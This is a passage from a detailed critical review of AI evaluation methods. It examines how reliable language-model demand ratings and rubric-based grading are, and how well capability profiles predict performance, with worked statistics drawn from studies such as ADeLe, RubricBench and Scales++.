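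With a correlation of 0.09, one model's ratings are almost no help in predicting the other's. Vague rubrics could explain this, but so could the items. If hardly any text questions require the solver to remember to do something later, nearly all the ratings will be low, and a few stray differences will largely determine the correlation. Having both models rate items written to test different levels of prospective memory would show which explanation is right.

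For the other 16 capabilities, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. The researchers conclude that the disagreements were mostly small and attribute them largely to differences in how the models use the scale, since GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini gave higher ones for semantic memory.

This explains only part of the disagreement. If one model rated every item a level higher than the other, the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.38 means that the two models also disagreed considerably about which items are more demanding. Ratings within one level of each other are not strong evidence of agreement here either, because many of the ratings are bunched together. For example, nearly all the ratings for the merged language demands are at level 1 or 2.

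The researchers averaged the two models' ratings, which reduces the noise. If two ratings are equally good and correlate at *r*, the reliability of their average is

2*r* / (1 + *r*)

This gives about 0.90 for the capability with the highest correlation and 0.55 for the one with the lowest, where nearly half of the variation in the averaged ratings would still be noise. Grouping capabilities reduces this noise further, but only if the errors on the capabilities in a group are largely independent.

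These figures don't prove that the workplace rubrics are worse than ADeLe's. If two raters' scores each had a standard deviation of 0.8 levels and their correlation was 0.38, their r_WG would be about 0.86, the same as GPT-4o's average in ADeLe. A fair comparison would need the same statistic for both sets of rubrics, on items with a similar spread of levels. The workplace figures also measure only agreement between two models, not how closely either would agree with a person using the same rubrics.

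### Recovering an intended rating

Another way to test a rater is to write items with a particular rating in mind and check whether the rater gives that rating. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with rubrics for 28 propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as risk aversion or cooperativeness, as opposed to capabilities.

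The rubrics use a scale from −3 to +3. An item's rating is the range of propensity levels at which a system would still choose the correct answer. In one example for cooperativeness, a company's server can either synchronise its defences with other servers or let a virus destroy it. A system with a mild preference for working alone would still cooperate, and only one with a strong aversion to cooperation would refuse. The range for this item therefore covers most of the scale.

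GPT-4o wrote the items, each with a target range. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then used the rubric to rate each item without seeing the target. Of the 8,374 items with a usable rating, GPT-5.1 matched the target range exactly for 30.5%, and both ends of its range were within one level of the target for 83.2%. The average overlap between the two ranges (the number of levels they share divided by the number that either covers) was 0.80.

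A rather crude rater could have beaten the last two figures, even though they look good. The battery has only six target ranges, each used for the same number of items. Three start at −3 and end at 0, +1 or +2, and the other three are their mirror images. A rater who could tell only which end of the scale a range started from could always choose the middle-length range of the three that start there. That rater would be exactly right on 33% of the items and within one level on all of them, with an average overlap of 0.88.

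The comparison puts GPT-5.1 at a slight disadvantage, because it was not told that there were only six possibilities. Still, the results provide little evidence that it could tell a strong propensity from a mild one. It also tended to overestimate the length of short ranges and underestimate that of long ones. It recovered about 8% of the shortest ranges exactly, compared with 52.5% and 59.7% for the two longest. The share it recovered exactly also varied by propensity, from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

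A mismatch does not show which model was wrong, since GPT-4o may have written an item that missed its target. Romero and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for the ranges and present the comparison as a check of internal consistency. The 30.5% is also not directly comparable to ADeLe's results, because a rater has to get two numbers right for a range and only one for a demand level. Human ratings of a sample of the same items could show whether the model writing the items or the model rating them was wrong more often.

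### Is it circular to let language models rate the tests they take?

In all these projects, language models rate the items on tests that language models take. The workplace study raises the objection that this could be circular, since a model might rate a problem as demanding just because it could not solve it.

The study's reply is that the rater and the test taker have different roles. The rater only classifies items using a rubric written by human experts, and earlier research has found that language models agree well with experts on this kind of work. This is partly reasonable, but the same model can have both roles. GPT-4o was both ADeLe's rater and one of the 15 systems tested on it, and Gemini 3 Flash helped to rate the workplace battery before coming second in the workplace profiles. Good agreement on earlier rubrics also doesn't guarantee good agreement on new ones, as the two dropped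 capabilities show.

Comparing different raters tests more directly whether GPT-4o's ratings reflect its own weaknesses. If they do, they should predict its failures unusually well, and another model's ratings should predict them clearly less well. With GPT-4o's ratings, GPT-4o is the most predictable of the 15 systems, with an AUROC of 0.881 on familiar tasks. But when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3's ratings instead, the AUROC was 0.876, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable.

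The average over all 15 systems fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.838 to 0.835. With the small Llama model's ratings, GPT-4o's AUROC fell by 0.034 and the average by 0.035. GPT-4o is therefore hardly any more predictable when it rates the items itself. This is the best evidence against the simple version of the objection.

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether differences between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's consensus were related to GPT-4o's failures. Across the 18 rubrics, the correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 and averaged −0.06, which they take as a sign that the two are mostly unrelated. But the average is misleading because positive and negative correlations cancel out. With 50 items, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.28 roughly once in 20 cases, and five of the 18 were beyond it. The two may be related on some rubrics, but not in a consistent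 direction.

Among the items that people rated 0 on applied sciences, GPT-4o solved all 10 that it had rated higher and failed 7 of the 12 that it had also rated 0. This is the opposite of what the objection predicts, so GPT-4o was not exaggerating the demands of questions it could not answer.

The supplement's discussion of individual items is less helpful because it reverses the direction of the disagreement. It says that GPT-4o rated some items as easier than people did and then solved them, but its own table shows that GPT-4o rated these items, including the question about fertilisation, as harder. If GPT-4o's success on such an item supports either rating, it supports the people's lower one.

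These checks do not fully answer the objection, because replacing one language model with another cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Models trained on similar text may well judge difficulty in similar ways. Such shared mistakes are likely on very hard items. For example, one item asks whether there is a polynomial in three variables that identifies exactly the whole numbers that are not perfect squares. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave it a 5 on quantitative reasoning, and GPT-4o failed to solve it. The rubrics tell raters to consider the minimum way of solving a task, but a rater who cannot find any solution has to guess what that is. Adding a worked solution to the rater's instructions would probably help both models and people.

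Zhou and colleagues also argue that demand levels have no ground truth, that human ratings are not a gold standard, and that ratings should be judged partly by how well they predict success. But ratings that merely reflected which items language models fail would also predict well, so predictive accuracy alone cannot rule out circularity.

Prediction and agreement with people are much stronger evidence together than separately. If people can largely reproduce the ratings from the rubric and the item, and the same ratings predict which items a system will fail, it is hard to dismiss the ratings as a record of the rater's own failures. The evidence of agreement with people is still thin, because it comes from five authors and 900 items.

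Items with a built-in order of difficulty could be used to check ratings without relying on people's opinions or AI systems' results. Zhou and colleagues considered generating reasoning problems with more and more components to calibrate their scales, but decided against it because each series would have had its own unit, not comparable with the others. Testing a rater doesn't require a common unit, though, because rating a ten-step deduction as easier than a three-step one of the same kind is wrong whatever the unit.

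## How reliable are rubrics that grade an AI's answers?

A capability profile depends on grades as well as demand ratings. If a grader passes a wrong answer, the system gets credit for demands it did not meet. Grading is fairly easy in ADeLe, where every question has an answer key. For business advice, lesson plans or pictures, even experts write quite different lists of criteria for the same question.

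### Grading against a known answer

In ADeLe, two language models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the items on which both clearly agreed about GPT-4o's answer. This filter doesn't guarantee that the other 14 systems' answers are easy to grade. For example, GPT-4o may give a plain number where another system gives an equivalent formula. The other systems' answers could still receive scores of 3, which the researchers counted as successes.

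The hand check of 100 gradings found two errors. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Grading fifteen systems on 16,108 items produces about 240,000 grades, so a 2% error rate would mean nearly 5,000 wrong grades. These would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but 100 gradings are too few to show whether errors cluster at one demand level or in one system's answers.

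Suppose a system truly solves half of the items at level 4, so that its capability level, the point where it succeeds 50% of the time, is 4. If the grader wrongly passes one answer in 100 and wrongly fails another, the errors cancel. If it only wrongly passes two, the observed success rate is 52%. Near its midpoint, a logistic curve with steepness *k* falls by about 25*k* percentage points per level. With *k* = 1, two extra points raise the measured capability level by 0.08, and seven extra points raise it by 0.28. On a flatter curve with *k* = 0.5, these shifts double. Grading errors are therefore probably a smaller problem for ADeLe than the demand ratings, which are often off by a whole level.

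Lenient grading inflates low success rates more than high ones. If a system solves 5% of the items at level 5 and the grader passes one in ten of its wrong answers, the observed rate is 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

A test can also be unfair even when the grading is accurate. Most of the systems could write at most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the reasoning models could write 16,384. A grader will correctly fail an answer that is cut off before the result, even if the system was on its way to solving the problem. The shorter limit would therefore lower the ordinary models' levels relative to those of the reasoning models, and checking the grades would not reveal this.

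### Different rubrics for the same answer

Without an answer key, two graders can disagree because they use different rubrics, because they read a vague criterion differently, or because one of them misapplies a clear criterion. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which one led to a disagreement.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who does not fit its collaborative culture. An automated pipeline turned each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted yes/no criteria, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each criterion as met or not.

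To validate the automated grading, three people experienced in grading business cases each wrote a rubric before seeing the AI's answer, then used it to grade the answer. They saw the automated rubric and score only afterwards. The published comparison covers ten answers that all three graded. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

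This figure doesn't measure how much the rubrics differed in content. Two rubrics with ten criteria each could check entirely different things, and a rubric with 12 could check the same things as one with eight if its author split some points in two. The scores are more informative. Only 47% of the pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Automated and human scores were within ten points of each other in 40% of comparisons, and their rank correlation was 0.54.

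The automated grader therefore agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with one another, but their own agreement was not very high, and ten answers is a small sample. The human graders also rated every automated rubric as acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weak support, because approving a sensible checklist is much easier than writing the same one independently.

A capability profile counts each answer as a success or a failure, with no partial credit, so building one from rubric scores also requires choosing a pass mark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on an average question, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. If success required meeting every criterion, the model would appear to be at the limit of its ability. With a lower pass mark, most of the same answers might count as successes.

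The chance of full marks also depends on how finely the rubric divides its criteria. If a system has an independent 88% chance of meeting each criterion, it will meet all of them 53% of the time when there are five and 28% of the time when there are ten. Splitting each criterion in two could therefore make the system look less capable without requiring anything new of it.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of rubric matters. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses for which people's preferences were already known, selected to include hard cases, such as pairs where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

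Two people and Google's Gemini then chose the better response in each of 100 random pairs, using either the human-written rubric or one written by Gemini. The table shows how often they chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the rubric changed accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while replacing the judge changed it by only 7 to 9. The people weren't tested without a rubric, so we don't know whether the human-written rubrics helped them or the Gemini-written ones misled them. Language models were tested without one on the full benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash's own rubrics raised its accuracy only from 56.4% to 58.0%, while the human-written rubrics raised it to 85.3%.

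In one example of how a rubric can fail, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%.

Longer lists did not solve the problem. In a comparison of five methods for generating rubrics, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. Some of these extra criteria may be reasonable, since the human list was meant to contain only the essentials. But the low accuracy suggests many of them distracted the judge. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better response is more obvious.

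### Vague criteria

Graders can interpret the same rubric differently. Patel and colleagues give an example rubric for a question about a company considering entering the European market. One criterion is that the answer "computes or discusses" when the investment would break even, so a strict grader might want a calculation where a generous one would accept a sentence. Another criterion requires the correct market size, which the solution puts at roughly 11 billion euros, but doesn't specify whether 9 billion would be close enough. Requiring a calculation for the first criterion and setting a tolerance for the second would remove both problems.

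Good criteria are harder to write for some kinds of work. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) describes L2-Bench, which tests how well AI systems plan lessons, give feedback and do other language-teaching work. In a pilot, 39 master's students gave 1,128 ratings to 325 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. They mostly agreed that the tasks were realistic (4.24 on average) but were less sure that the criteria could distinguish good responses from poor ones (3.93). The criteria for giving feedback and for presenting new language were among the lowest rated.

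The students hardly agreed about which criteria were adequate. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. The students judged the quality of the criteria but did not grade any answers with them, so this result does not show that grading would be equally inconsistent. Most of the students were also not teachers. Edgell and colleagues plan a larger study with practitioners, some of whom will apply the criteria.

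The researchers take a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 as early evidence that the tasks measure one underlying concept. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of questions yields high or low scores for the same people. A simpler possible explanation is that the figure reflects the students' grading habits more than the benchmark. If some students were generous on nearly all the criteria and others were strict on nearly all of them, alpha would be high and agreement between students would be low, as observed. With 325 tasks, an average correlation of only about 0.06 between tasks is enough to produce an alpha of 0.95.

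Rubric writers can improve agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about, but the rubric then covers less. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with 27 people from three communities: blind and partially sighted people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed images of six objects, such as a guide cane and a Kasavu saree, and explained what made an image appropriate or not. They disagreed about 33% of the images.

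The researchers turned the discussions into rubrics of yes/no criteria and excluded the contested ones. For example, participants could not agree whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the result matched the majority view for over 80% of them. This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because the same judgements had shaped the rubrics. The comparison also used only the majority view, so the score would not reflect a participant's objection to red tape.

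The workshops produced criteria that a language model had missed. GPT-4o's rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. But its rubric for the saree was much like the community's.

### Different verdicts from the same rubric

Graders can disagree even when the criteria are clear. With identical human-written rubrics, people chose the better response 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judging model marked one response as failing this requirement but still chose it because its explanation was better. A rule that failing an essential requirement rules a response out might have prevented this, whereas a clearer criterion would not have.

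Patel and colleagues had three language models from different companies grade the same answers to all 615 questions with the same rubrics. All three put the competing systems in the same order overall, but they produced identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since a single criterion can separate two systems that otherwise have equal scores. Still, errors on single questions matter more for a capability profile than for a league table, because a league table averages over all the questions, while a profile sorts them by demand level and may have only a hundred or so at some levels.

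Johnson and colleagues generated 50 new images of each object and compared GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria with those of the researcher who had led the writing of that object's rubric. The two agreed 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement and 43% on the shape of a boat's stern. Valid braille cells are clearly defined, so GPT-4o probably could not see the pattern well enough. A simple check is to have a second person apply the same criterion. If the two people agree with each other but not with the model, the wording is not the problem.

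### When nearly all answers get the same grade

An image passed only if it met every criterion in its rubric. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on whether an image passed for 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. Agreement differs widely between objects after correcting for chance, as shown by the kappa values in the last column of the table, which are calculated from the study's percentages.

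| Object | Images the researcher passed | Overall agreement | Agreement on passed images | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 87% | 0.57 |
| Mridangam (a drum) | 10% | 84% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 65% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi (a board game) | 18% | 78% | 22% | 0.14 |
| Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) | 0% | 83% | none to compare | 0 |

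For the board game, the researcher passed nine of the 50 images, and GPT-4o passed only about two of those nine. Failing every image would have produced 82% agreement with the researcher, more than GPT-4o's 78%, so the low kappa reflects a real weakness in how GPT-4o graded these images.

The drum's low kappa is partly due to how the images were split between appropriate and inappropriate. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate for the drum as for the cane, on both appropriate and inappropriate images. If 40% of the drum images had been appropriate and GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates, kappa would have been about 0.61 instead of 0.40.

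Some results from *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) help show how extreme the effect can be. The benchmark has AI models control simulated robot arms. Three annotators judged each attempt on nine criteria, such as whether the model had located its target or corrected an error. They were unanimous on 95.7% of the labels, and kappa was 0.942. For the three best models, most annotators judged that the model had located its target in every one of 280 attempts.

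Suppose that for one of these models, a single annotator dissented in four of the 280 attempts, and all the other labels were "yes". The three annotators would be unanimous 98.6% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about zero. Since 99.5% of the labels would be "yes", two labels picked at random would agree 99.05% of the time, and so would two annotators judging the same attempt. With the same four disagreements and an even mix of "yes" and "no", kappa would be 0.98.

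The published kappa is high because it pools all the criteria and all 12 models, and the agreement figures imply that roughly half the labels were "yes". It does not measure how well the annotators would recognise a model that had missed its target, because the best models produced no clear misses. Adding attempts with deliberate mistakes would test this directly.

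## Does a profile predict success on new tasks and benchmarks?

An item's demand levels help predict whether a language model will solve it, even when the item comes from a benchmark the assessor wasn't trained on. Predictions for new benchmarks are good for ordinary models such as GPT-4o but much weaker for reasoning models such as o1. There is less evidence on whether a system's capability profile predicts success, because the main experiments didn't use it.

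### Three tests for each model

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of their 15 models. Each assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items by simple tests, such as whether the demand level for logical reasoning is above 3, and the forest averages the trees' estimates of the chance of success. The assessor receives 19 numbers for each item, the 18 demand levels and unguessability. It learns from the model's graded answers which combinations of these numbers tend to go with failure. It does not receive the item's text or the model's capability profile.

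For familiar tasks, the researchers split the battery into ten parts, trained the assessor on nine and used it to predict results on the tenth, repeating this until every item had a prediction. They withheld whole tasks for the new-task test and whole benchmarks for the new-benchmark test.

The researchers compared the demand-based assessor with two other assessors that use the text of the question. The first averages the GloVe embeddings of all the words in a question and gives the average to a random forest. GloVe embeddings are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the whole question. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

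| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

These averages weight each model by its accuracy on the battery, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. Zhou and colleagues chose these weights because stronger models are more representative of present and future systems. Equal weights would make little difference, giving the demand-based assessor scores of 0.825 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks.

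Suppose a company uses o1 but has a person answer the 20% of questions with the lowest predicted chance of success. Without this filter, o1 fails about 16% of the questions in the battery. With it, o1 would fail about 7% of the remaining questions at an AUROC of 0.85, which its assessor reaches on familiar tasks, and about 11% at 0.71, the figure for new benchmarks. These estimates assume that the predictions for o1's successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The filter is still useful on new benchmarks, but it removes far fewer mistakes.

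### Recognising the benchmark

An assessor's success on familiar tasks may come partly from recognising which benchmark an item belongs to. Suppose a model solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size. An assessor that predicts 90% for every item in the first and 30% for every item in the second has an AUROC of 0.81 and perfect calibration, but it can't tell an easy item from a hard one within either benchmark.

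A fine-tuned language model can easily learn such differences from the wording and format of the questions. This would explain why the Llama assessor matches the demand-based one on familiar tasks but falls behind on new benchmarks, for which it has no past success rate to use. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that the demand-based assessor is less prone to overfitting to irrelevant features of the text. It can probably still overfit, since benchmarks also have typical demand profiles.

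On new benchmarks, the word-embedding assessor does worse than guessing for seven of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-405B. The test design may be partly responsible. When the researchers withhold a hard benchmark, the remaining training items are easier on average. An assessor that has learned little except the average success rate will therefore predict more success on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. If the researchers pooled the predictions for all benchmarks before computing AUROC, this pattern would push the result below 0.5. The demand-based assessor's lead of 0.27 over word embeddings would then exaggerate how much better it predicts success on individual items.

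Pooling would also make the calibration error less informative about any single benchmark. If an assessor predicts 70% for every item in two new benchmarks of equal size, and the model solves 90% of one and 50% of the other, the errors cancel and the pooled calibration error is zero. An average error of 0.037 therefore doesn't mean that an evaluator could predict the score on a particular new benchmark to within four percentage points. Reporting AUROC and calibration separately for each withheld benchmark would resolve both problems.

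### Why o1 is harder to predict than GPT-4o

AUROC on new benchmarks also differs a lot between models, which the average doesn't show. The last three columns of the table below all give this AUROC. Logistic regression, a simpler assessor from Zhou and colleagues' supplement, adds up the same 19 numbers with fixed weights and converts the sum into a chance of success.

| Model | Share of battery solved | Random forest, familiar tasks | Random forest | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned Llama |
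|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 | 0.814 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46% | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.721 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.704 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.828 | 0.691 | 0.612 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.813 | 0.676 | 0.640 | 0.649 |

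The demand-based assessor's AUROC is lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, by an average of 0.13 for the six reasoning models and 0.05 for the other nine.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figures on new benchmarks mainly to a lack of varied data. The battery has only 63 tasks, and some benchmarks, such as the one on chemistry, combine demands in ways that rarely occur elsewhere, so the assessor has to extrapolate when these benchmarks are missing from its training data. The battery also has few items that the strongest models reliably fail, so even at level 5 their success rates stay well above zero.

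Gaps in the training data plausibly explain the general decline, but not why AUROC falls more for o1 than for GPT-4o, since both assessors are trained on the same items with the same demand levels. The shortage of very hard items could explain the result for o1, but not for the smaller reasoning models, which are not too strong for the battery. The 14B DeepSeek model solves almost exactly as much of the battery as GPT-4o, yet its AUROC falls by 0.14, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o. The 7B model solves much less than GPT-4o, and its AUROC also falls by 0.14. Like o1, both DeepSeek models reason at length before answering.

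Randomness in the models' answers is not a good explanation either. The researchers ran the reasoning models at settings that make their answers vary between attempts, and all other models at temperature 0. This variation makes individual successes harder to predict, but it should also have lowered the AUROC on familiar tasks, where o1 still reaches 0.853.

The researchers also take the low calibration errors as a sign that missing data are the main problem. On new benchmarks, the calibration error is 0.015 for o1 and 0.058 for GPT-4o. The argument is weak for o1, which solves 84% of the battery, because predicting 84% for every item would also give a low calibration error.

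Logistic regression, a simpler method, predicts GPT-4o's success on new benchmarks almost as well as the random forest does, so higher demands seem to make failure more likely in much the same way across benchmarks. For o1, logistic regression does only moderately better than guessing. Perhaps long reasoning prevents many of the failures that come from hard logic or arithmetic, and the remaining failures depend more on peculiarities of each benchmark, such as its notation for molecules or mistakes in its answer key. A breakdown of o1's failures by benchmark would help test this.

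The advantage over the fine-tuned Llama also shrinks for reasoning models. On new benchmarks it averages 0.08 for the nine ordinary models but only 0.02 for the six reasoning models, and for o1 the two assessors are practically equal. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the overall average of 0.747 probably overstates how well the method would work for them.

### How new were the new benchmarks?

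The 20 benchmarks come from nine papers, and 14 of them share a paper with another benchmark. TimeBench, a collection of questions about dates and the order of events, supplies six of the 20. If the researchers withhold one of these, TimeQA, the training data may still contain MenatQA and TempReason, which test much the same reasoning. Withholding all the benchmarks from one paper at a time would be a stricter test.

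The new-task test is even less demanding. It counts each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as a separate task, so an assessor tested on the law questions may have been trained on thousands of questions in the same format from history, philosophy and other subjects.

All the withheld benchmarks passed the same selection as the rest of the battery, so they contain fairly difficult text questions with known answers. GPT-4o is the most predictable of the 15 models, perhaps partly because the researchers filtered based on the grading of its answers but not those of the other models.

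The experiments support the headline claim in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* for unseen exam-style questions, a narrower range of tasks than most readers would assume. They don't show whether an assessor could predict that an agent will finish a long software repair, or that a chatbot will calm an angry customer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their battery has few benchmarks that require dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions.

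### How strong were the rivals?

The usual alternative in AI evaluation is to predict the model's average score for every item, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 within a benchmark. People may not do much better. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues cites Nicholas Carlini's forecasting challenge, in which human predictions of GPT-4's successes were only marginally better than chance. Compared with these baselines, an AUROC of 0.747 is a considerable improvement.

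Averaged word embeddings are a weak baseline, because the average is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The fine-tuned Llama is stronger, but it had to learn what makes a question hard from about 14,500 examples, whereas the demand-based assessor starts from the judgements of GPT-4o, a much larger model. GPT-4o's single difficulty rating scored 0.699 on new benchmarks, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama. So it is the fairest baseline, and the 19 ADeLe numbers outperform it by only about 0.05.

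It would also have been useful to test how well each model's own confidence predicts its success. The supplement cites earlier work in which assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, but the comparison on ADeLe doesn't include this method. A model's own confidence is especially interesting for reasoning models, since they can check their work before reporting how confident they are.

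The comparison of training times also favours the demand-based assessor more than it should. It trains in about four seconds on a laptop, against 160 seconds for word embeddings and 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama, but these figures leave out the time and computation needed to collect the ratings. To make predictions for a new benchmark with 1,000 items, an evaluator would first have to collect 18,000 demand ratings from a language model. That may be worthwhile if many systems will be tested on the same items, or if mistakes would have serious consequences.

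### Predicting from the capability profile

Each assessor described so far works for only one model. Zhou and colleagues also trained a single assessor on the results of all 15 models, with a label for the model as an additional input. It did about as well as the separate assessors on familiar tasks (0.838) and slightly worse on new benchmarks (0.735). A label can't help predict the results of a model that was not in the training data, but a capability profile could, because it describes the new model on the same scales as the items.

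The formula with which the researchers compared ADeLe and Bloom's taxonomy uses the profile in this way, without a trained assessor. For each of the 18 dimensions, it converts the difference between the system's capability level *c* and the item's demand level *d* into a chance of success:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*c* − *d*)))

The chance is 50% when the two levels are equal, 73% when the system is one level above the demand and 27% when it is one level below. A nineteenth number, *g*, is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four equally plausible options and 0 for a fully open-ended one. The formula combines the 19 numbers by a generalised mean:

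*S* = [(*p*₁^*r* + *p*₂^*r* + … + *p*₁₈^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19]^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* gets smaller, low values count more, and at *r* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nineteenth root of the product.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, a system has levels 5 and 2 on them, and an item requires level 3 on both. The differences are 2 and −1, which give chances of 0.88 and 0.27. The table shows the combined prediction with and without answer options.

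| Value of *r* | Four answer options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 47% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 10% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 39% | 0% |

The last cell shows a problem with the formula. At *r* = 0, one factor is zero for every fully open-ended question, so the whole product is zero and the formula predicts certain failure however capable the system is, unless the researchers replaced the zero with a small positive number. At *r* = 0.25, a system with a 100% chance of success on all 18 dimensions would still get a prediction of only 81% on such a question.

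Averaging over so many dimensions also gives too little weight to a single missing capability. Suppose a system has a 99% chance on each of the 18 dimensions and the question is open-ended. With *r* = 0.25, the formula predicts an 80% chance of success. If the question requires four levels more than the system has on one dimension, the chance on that dimension falls to 2%, but the overall prediction falls only to 69%. The formula would therefore predict that a system that knows almost no chemistry can still solve most of the hard chemistry questions whose other demands it easily meets.

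The formula does surprisingly well given these defects. With *r* = 0.25, which gave the best AUROC of the three values, the weighted average AUROC was 0.757 and the calibration error was 0.106. The ordinary average gave 0.741 and 0.137, and the geometric mean 0.738 and 0.206. AUROC again varied by model, from 0.826 for GPT-4o to 0.734 for o1 and 0.614 for Babbage-002.

The formula's 0.757 does not show that it beats the assessor's 0.747 on new benchmarks. The supplement describes no withheld items for the formula, so the capability levels apparently came from the same 16,108 items whose results it then predicted. The researchers also compared the three values of *r* on these results. The formula's score is better compared with the assessor's 0.839 on familiar tasks, though even this comparison slightly favors the formula, because the assessor never trained on the items it was predicting.

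The formula has only 18 levels for each model, so it can't have memorised individual answers. The capability levels therefore contain information about which items a system will solve. But this test doesn't show how well they would predict results on a new benchmark. Researchers could check this with data they already have, by computing each profile from 19 benchmarks and predicting results on the twentieth.

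### Choosing a small test by demand profile

Evaluators often want to predict a total score instead of individual successes, because running a large benchmark on every version of a model is expensive. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses demand profiles to choose a small sample of questions and estimates the full score from that sample. The researchers work at Thomson Reuters, Oxford and Imperial College, so this is also a test of the ADeLe rubrics by a separate team.

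GPT-4o rates every item on 16 of the rubrics, leaving out atypicality and volume. A clustering procedure groups items with similar demand profiles, and the evaluators test the model on the item closest to the centre of each group. They then make two estimates of the full score. The first is the average result on the chosen items, weighted by group size. For the second, they fit a logistic curve to these results for each dimension and use the 16 curves to predict the model's success on the remaining items. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

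Bean and colleagues tried this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks with 28,659 items, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard academic questions. They used existing results from 95 models for the leaderboard and tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the exam. Scales++ Lite is a cheaper version that uses a small neural network instead of GPT-4o as the rater. The table gives the average error of the estimated score in percentage points.

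| Benchmark and share of items tested | Random sample | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 0.5% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 1% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 0.5% | 6.6 | 5.6 | not tested |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 1% | 5.3 | 3.5 | not tested |
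| Humanity's Last Exam, 2% | 3.2 | 2.9 | not tested |

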